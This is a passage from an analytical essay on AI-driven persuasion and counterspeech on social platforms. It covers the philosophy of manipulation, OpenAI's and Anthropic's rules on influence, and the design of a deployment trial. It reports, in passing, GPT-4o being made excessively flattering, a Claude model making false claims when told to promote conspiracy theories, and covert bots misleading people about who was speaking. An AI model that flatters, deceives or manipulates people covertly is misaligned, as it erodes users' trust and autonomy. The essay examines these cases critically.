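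Errors also grow with scale. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue against conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and a second AI system rated 4% of them false. That is roughly one false claim for every two conversations, or half a million in a million conversations. Newer models may do better, but a single model may repeat the same mistake to everyone who raises the subject, whereas human moderators make different mistakes from one another. Participants' trust in AI also rose after these conversations, and in the first experiment it rose more when the model had misled them, so users can't be relied on to catch the errors.

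The trials also provide little evidence about contested opinions. Researchers who rebuked people for slurs rarely had to defend their view of better behavior. A system that chose its targets less carefully could also rebuke people for wanting less immigration.

Deciding which side an AI system should take is harder for conspiracy theories than for slurs, but still easy. In the 2026 experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of participants' theories false and 2% true, so a system told to argue against every such theory would argue against a true one about one time in 50. On abortion or taxation, a fact-check can't settle which side the system should take. The conversations would probably still persuade people, since Costello and colleagues cite research in which language models changed people's support for presidential candidates.

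Few people seem to want an AI's advice on how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations with its model Claude. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, or roughly one election conversation in 50. More often, people asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where candidates stood on an issue.

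The risks also depend on who runs the system. Academic teams mostly wrote their messages in advance, stopped after a few weeks and earned nothing from users' attention. A company would keep adjusting the messages to improve some measure. If that measure were deletions, the system could end up intimidating users, because people also delete posts when they are frightened. Worse, a government could use the same software against its critics while calling it a program against harmful speech.

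### Persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, from manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding. It adds that many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behavior. On this view, a good outcome does not excuse manipulative methods, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), citing the philosopher Michael Klenk, notes that a system that aims at healthier behavior or better learning may still use them.

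Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their definitions give different verdicts on labelled bots. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that definition, a bot that discloses what it is and what it is meant to achieve would mostly not be manipulative. Klenk instead argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator picks whatever works without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. By that definition, a labelled bot that a company tuned purely for deletions would still be manipulative.

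The tested messages fall at different points along this line. A debunking conversation that answers someone's reasons with accurate evidence is rational persuasion on either account. Munger's accounts made a true point about hurting people but misled the men about who was making it. An accuracy reminder offers no argument. Its best defense is that it directs attention to accuracy, which users already call extremely important, so most would probably endorse the reminder on reflection.

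Tailoring an argument to someone's values is more doubtful. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) warns that tailoring may lower resistance but also bypass critical reflection, and that a system's guesses about a user's values may be wrong or feel intrusive. A deployer would lose little by avoiding it, because neither appeals to values in the conversations about election fraud nor profiling in the Zurich experiment made a significant difference.

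Whose good the persuader serves also matters. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is a reason to argue or plead with him but not to compel him. A slur harms the person it targets, so discouraging it is not paternalism. Talking someone out of a belief he keeps to himself is closer to paternalism, though Mill would allow it as long as the method was argument. Hidden influence is harder to classify as arguing or compelling. It leaves people free to act but takes away their chance to answer back, so it is closer to compulsion than its defenders admit.

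Protecting third parties can justify stronger measures, such as blocking a threat. It does not automatically justify deception, because a platform can usually protect people openly. This justification also requires evidence that the third parties benefit, and few experiments collected any. Ferrali and Larreguy did, and the public replies seemed to harm the activists more than they helped them.

### Would the influence survive being made public?

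Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only by keeping its principle secret. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied a similar rule, taken from John Rawls, to "nudges", or changes in how choices are presented. They argued that a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend in public.

Whether a bot passes the test depends on what its operator discloses. A platform could announce that some of the critics on its site are software without labeling them. That would pass a weak version of the test because the policy is public, but users would then have reason to suspect every critic, including the human ones. To pass a stricter version, a bot's message would have to work even if the recipient knew, while reading it, who had sent it and why.

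Ballot and colleagues in effect ran the stricter test, and their debunking conversations kept more than half of their effect when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Munger's rebuke would probably do much worse on that test, because its apparent sender did not exist.

Passing the test does not make an influence legitimate. A majority might approve of a program that openly pressed a minority to drop its opinions.

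### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

In most of the trials, the researchers chose what to target, and their targets were fairly safe ones, such as slurs and fact-checked falsehoods. A permanent system would need someone with authority to choose the targets, and there are several candidates. Reddit moderators write rules for a community that people can leave. Community Notes depend on agreement across political divides, which is slow but makes it harder for one side to define the truth. A company can act faster and across a whole platform, but most users have no say in what it chooses.

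AI developers face the same problem when they decide how a model should treat disagreement. Lawfare, a site on law and security, reads Anthropic's rules on even-handedness as a form of Rawls's political liberalism, which seeks principles that people with different worldviews can all accept. It points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony before individual autonomy, and that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral. So even a persuader that only "helps people think for themselves" favors some values over others, though those values leave more room for competing views than most do.

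Defenders of deployment reasonably reply that platforms already shape what people do by choosing which posts appear first, whether to show a count of likes, and how many clicks a repost takes. Thaler and Sunstein argue that no presentation of choices is neutral. If a ranking system tuned for engagement already rewards insults, it makes little sense to object to a prompt that discourages them.

The argument that platforms already influence users supports better defaults and prompts, but gives little support to unsolicited persuasion. A platform has to put posts in some order, and any order influences people, but it doesn't have to send software into a conversation to argue with them. Platforms also exert their current influence without much accountability, which is a reason to demand more accountability before adding a stronger tool.

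### Comparing five kinds of deployment

| Form | Evidence | Justification | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user requests | Debunking conversations lowered belief by about a fifth for two months | The user agrees and can leave | Whether people then post fewer falsehoods |
| Labelled prompt from the platform | Twitter users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies over six weeks | It is open, brief and leaves the decision to the user | Whether any benefit outlasts the prompts |
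| A community's own bot | Posted rules raised newcomers' compliance by about 8 points in r/science | Moderators apply rules that members can see | Whether it reduces abuse in particular |
| Unsolicited labelled reply | On Polish Twitter, likes per view fell by 23% in one of four groups of tweets | Anyone may answer a public post | Any effect on the author, and the harm from mistakes |
| Covert persuader | Slurs fell after a rebuke from an apparent white man with 500 followers | Protecting others, if no open method would work | Independent replication, and whether it survives discovery |

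Help that users request has the strongest justification, and companies already offer it. Users ask Grok for fact-checks thousands of times a day. Researchers need to test how to make the answers accurate and easy to check. But requested help can't do much about people who never ask, who probably include most of those who post slurs.

For those people, a labelled prompt is the best-supported option. A large randomized trial found evidence for it in actual behavior, and it acts before anyone gets hurt. A language model could improve the prompt without having to win an argument, either by recognizing jokes and quotations that simpler classifiers wrongly flag or by explaining which rule a draft breaks.

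A community's own bot depends on local rules and on people to enforce them. In the experiment by Hemphill and colleagues, automated replies to insults had no overall effect on Reddit users, so moderators would do better to post clear rules first. They should also consult members who are often in the minority, because a bot that enforces a community's norms will also enforce its prejudices.

Unsolicited replies from labelled bots are worth testing, but not yet worth running as a program. People can see from the label that a bot is replying to them, but the label doesn't give them a way to refuse, so any such bot should let people opt out with one click.

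The case for covert persuasion is the weakest. Its best-known success is based on about 50 men who received the rebuke that worked, and its effects may disappear once people learn how common the method is. The argument that it protects others also fails wherever a prompt or a removal could protect them openly.

### What developers tell their models about influence

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behavior that restrict attempts to influence people. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is to facilitate human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should approach questions objectively by default. A user can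 ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because the user seems likely to prefer it.

OpenAI also warns in its new Model Spec that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but should not treat a predicted change of mind as the user's decision. Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply fits this rule almost exactly, because Twitter asked people to review the reply and still let them send it.

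OpenAI already had stricter rules for politics. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) barred OpenAI's models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups, though they could write a persuasive speech for a broad audience. Even if a user described himself and asked the model to change his mind about a candidate, it was to give general arguments rather than tailored ones. OpenAI reasoned that anyone could otherwise pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule seems to exclude the Zurich team's personalized replies on political subjects.

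In the same edition, OpenAI did ask for one kind of unrequested persuasion. If a user seems vulnerable to radicalization, the model should discourage extremist involvement without moralizing or lecturing. Few people would object to that goal, but it means OpenAI has already decided that some beliefs justify uninvited persuasion, at least when the person is talking to its model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* limits how far this can go by stating that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

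Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) focuses on how Claude influences people. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions, even through selective emphasis. Under these rules, Claude could tell someone that slurs hurt people, but could not invent a friend who had been hurt by one.

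Anthropic also argues for restraint because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. By default, Claude should therefore offer balanced information on political questions and avoid volunteering opinions. Under Anthropic's version of the publicity test, it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out.

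Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to get one-sided arguments for debate practice. They can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Its rules on avoiding harm cover whether Claude should help a person write a misleading message to somebody else. This distinction matters for counterspeech because in several experiments people posted replies that a model had drafted.

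Both developers also write mainly about users, who have chosen to talk to the model. Someone who gets an unsolicited reply on X hasn't chosen to and can't adjust the model's settings. Anthropic's ban on deception covers anyone Claude interacts with, but much of its guidance on protecting autonomy concerns users. Neither document was written as a code of conduct for bots that approach strangers, and anyone deploying such a bot would need one.

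Published rules are also poor evidence of what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission in the introduction to *Claude's Constitution* and adds that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited. More worryingly, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims in the persuasion experiments when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. A deployer should test the exact system it plans to run, including how that system responds to bad instructions.

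### The trial a deployer should run

A platform that wants to use labelled AI replies should compare four groups: users who get no message, a neutral message, a standard rebuke or a rebuke written by a language model. The neutral message, which most earlier experiments lacked, would show how much the content matters. All four groups should get the same notice that the platform is testing automated messages, and a way to opt out. The notice may change behavior a little, but it will do so equally in every group.

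The platform should randomize whole clusters of users who often talk to one another, rather than individuals. It can then compare bystanders in treated clusters with bystanders in untreated ones. This takes more people, because users in a cluster resemble each other. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power, a trial that randomized individuals would need about 6,270 people per group. With clusters of *m* people whose outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, the number grows by a factor of

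1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 50 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is 1.49, so the trial needs about 9,300 people per group, or 37,000 in all. Large platforms have run much bigger tests.

For six months, treated users should get a message whenever they make a qualifying post. The platform should then stop the messages in a random half of the treated clusters and follow everyone for another six months. If the improvement disappears where the messages stop, they work only while they continue, and the platform can decide whether the benefit justifies the continued intrusion. Comparing the two halves involves half as many people per group as the original comparison, so the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 1.4 times as large.

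Before the trial begins, the team should register one main outcome, such as the number of abusive posts per user over the first six months. Human raters who don't know which group a user was in should judge a random sample of posts, because the classifier that triggers the messages will miss disguised slurs. The team should also report total posts, the abusive share of posts, and what happened to users who left or lost their accounts.

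The team should measure harm separately. It should count further attacks on the people targeted, track whether those people post less or leave, and ask a sample of them whether the replies helped. It should measure whether bystanders still object to abuse themselves or leave that to the bot. It should also check a random sample of the bot's messages for mistakes and track what happens to the people the bot wrongly rebuked.

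An outside panel with the power to end the trial should examine these harms every month. It should stop a message on weaker evidence than the platform would need to claim a benefit. Suppose the panel stops a message if attacks on targets rise by an amount that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Over six monthly checks, a harmless message would have up to a 26% chance of being stopped by mistake (1 − 0.95^6). That is acceptable because the platform can test a wrongly stopped message again, but it can't undo the extra abuse that a harmful message causes. The panel should also end the trial if the results rule out the smallest benefit that the platform said beforehand would justify the program. The platform should commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they show.
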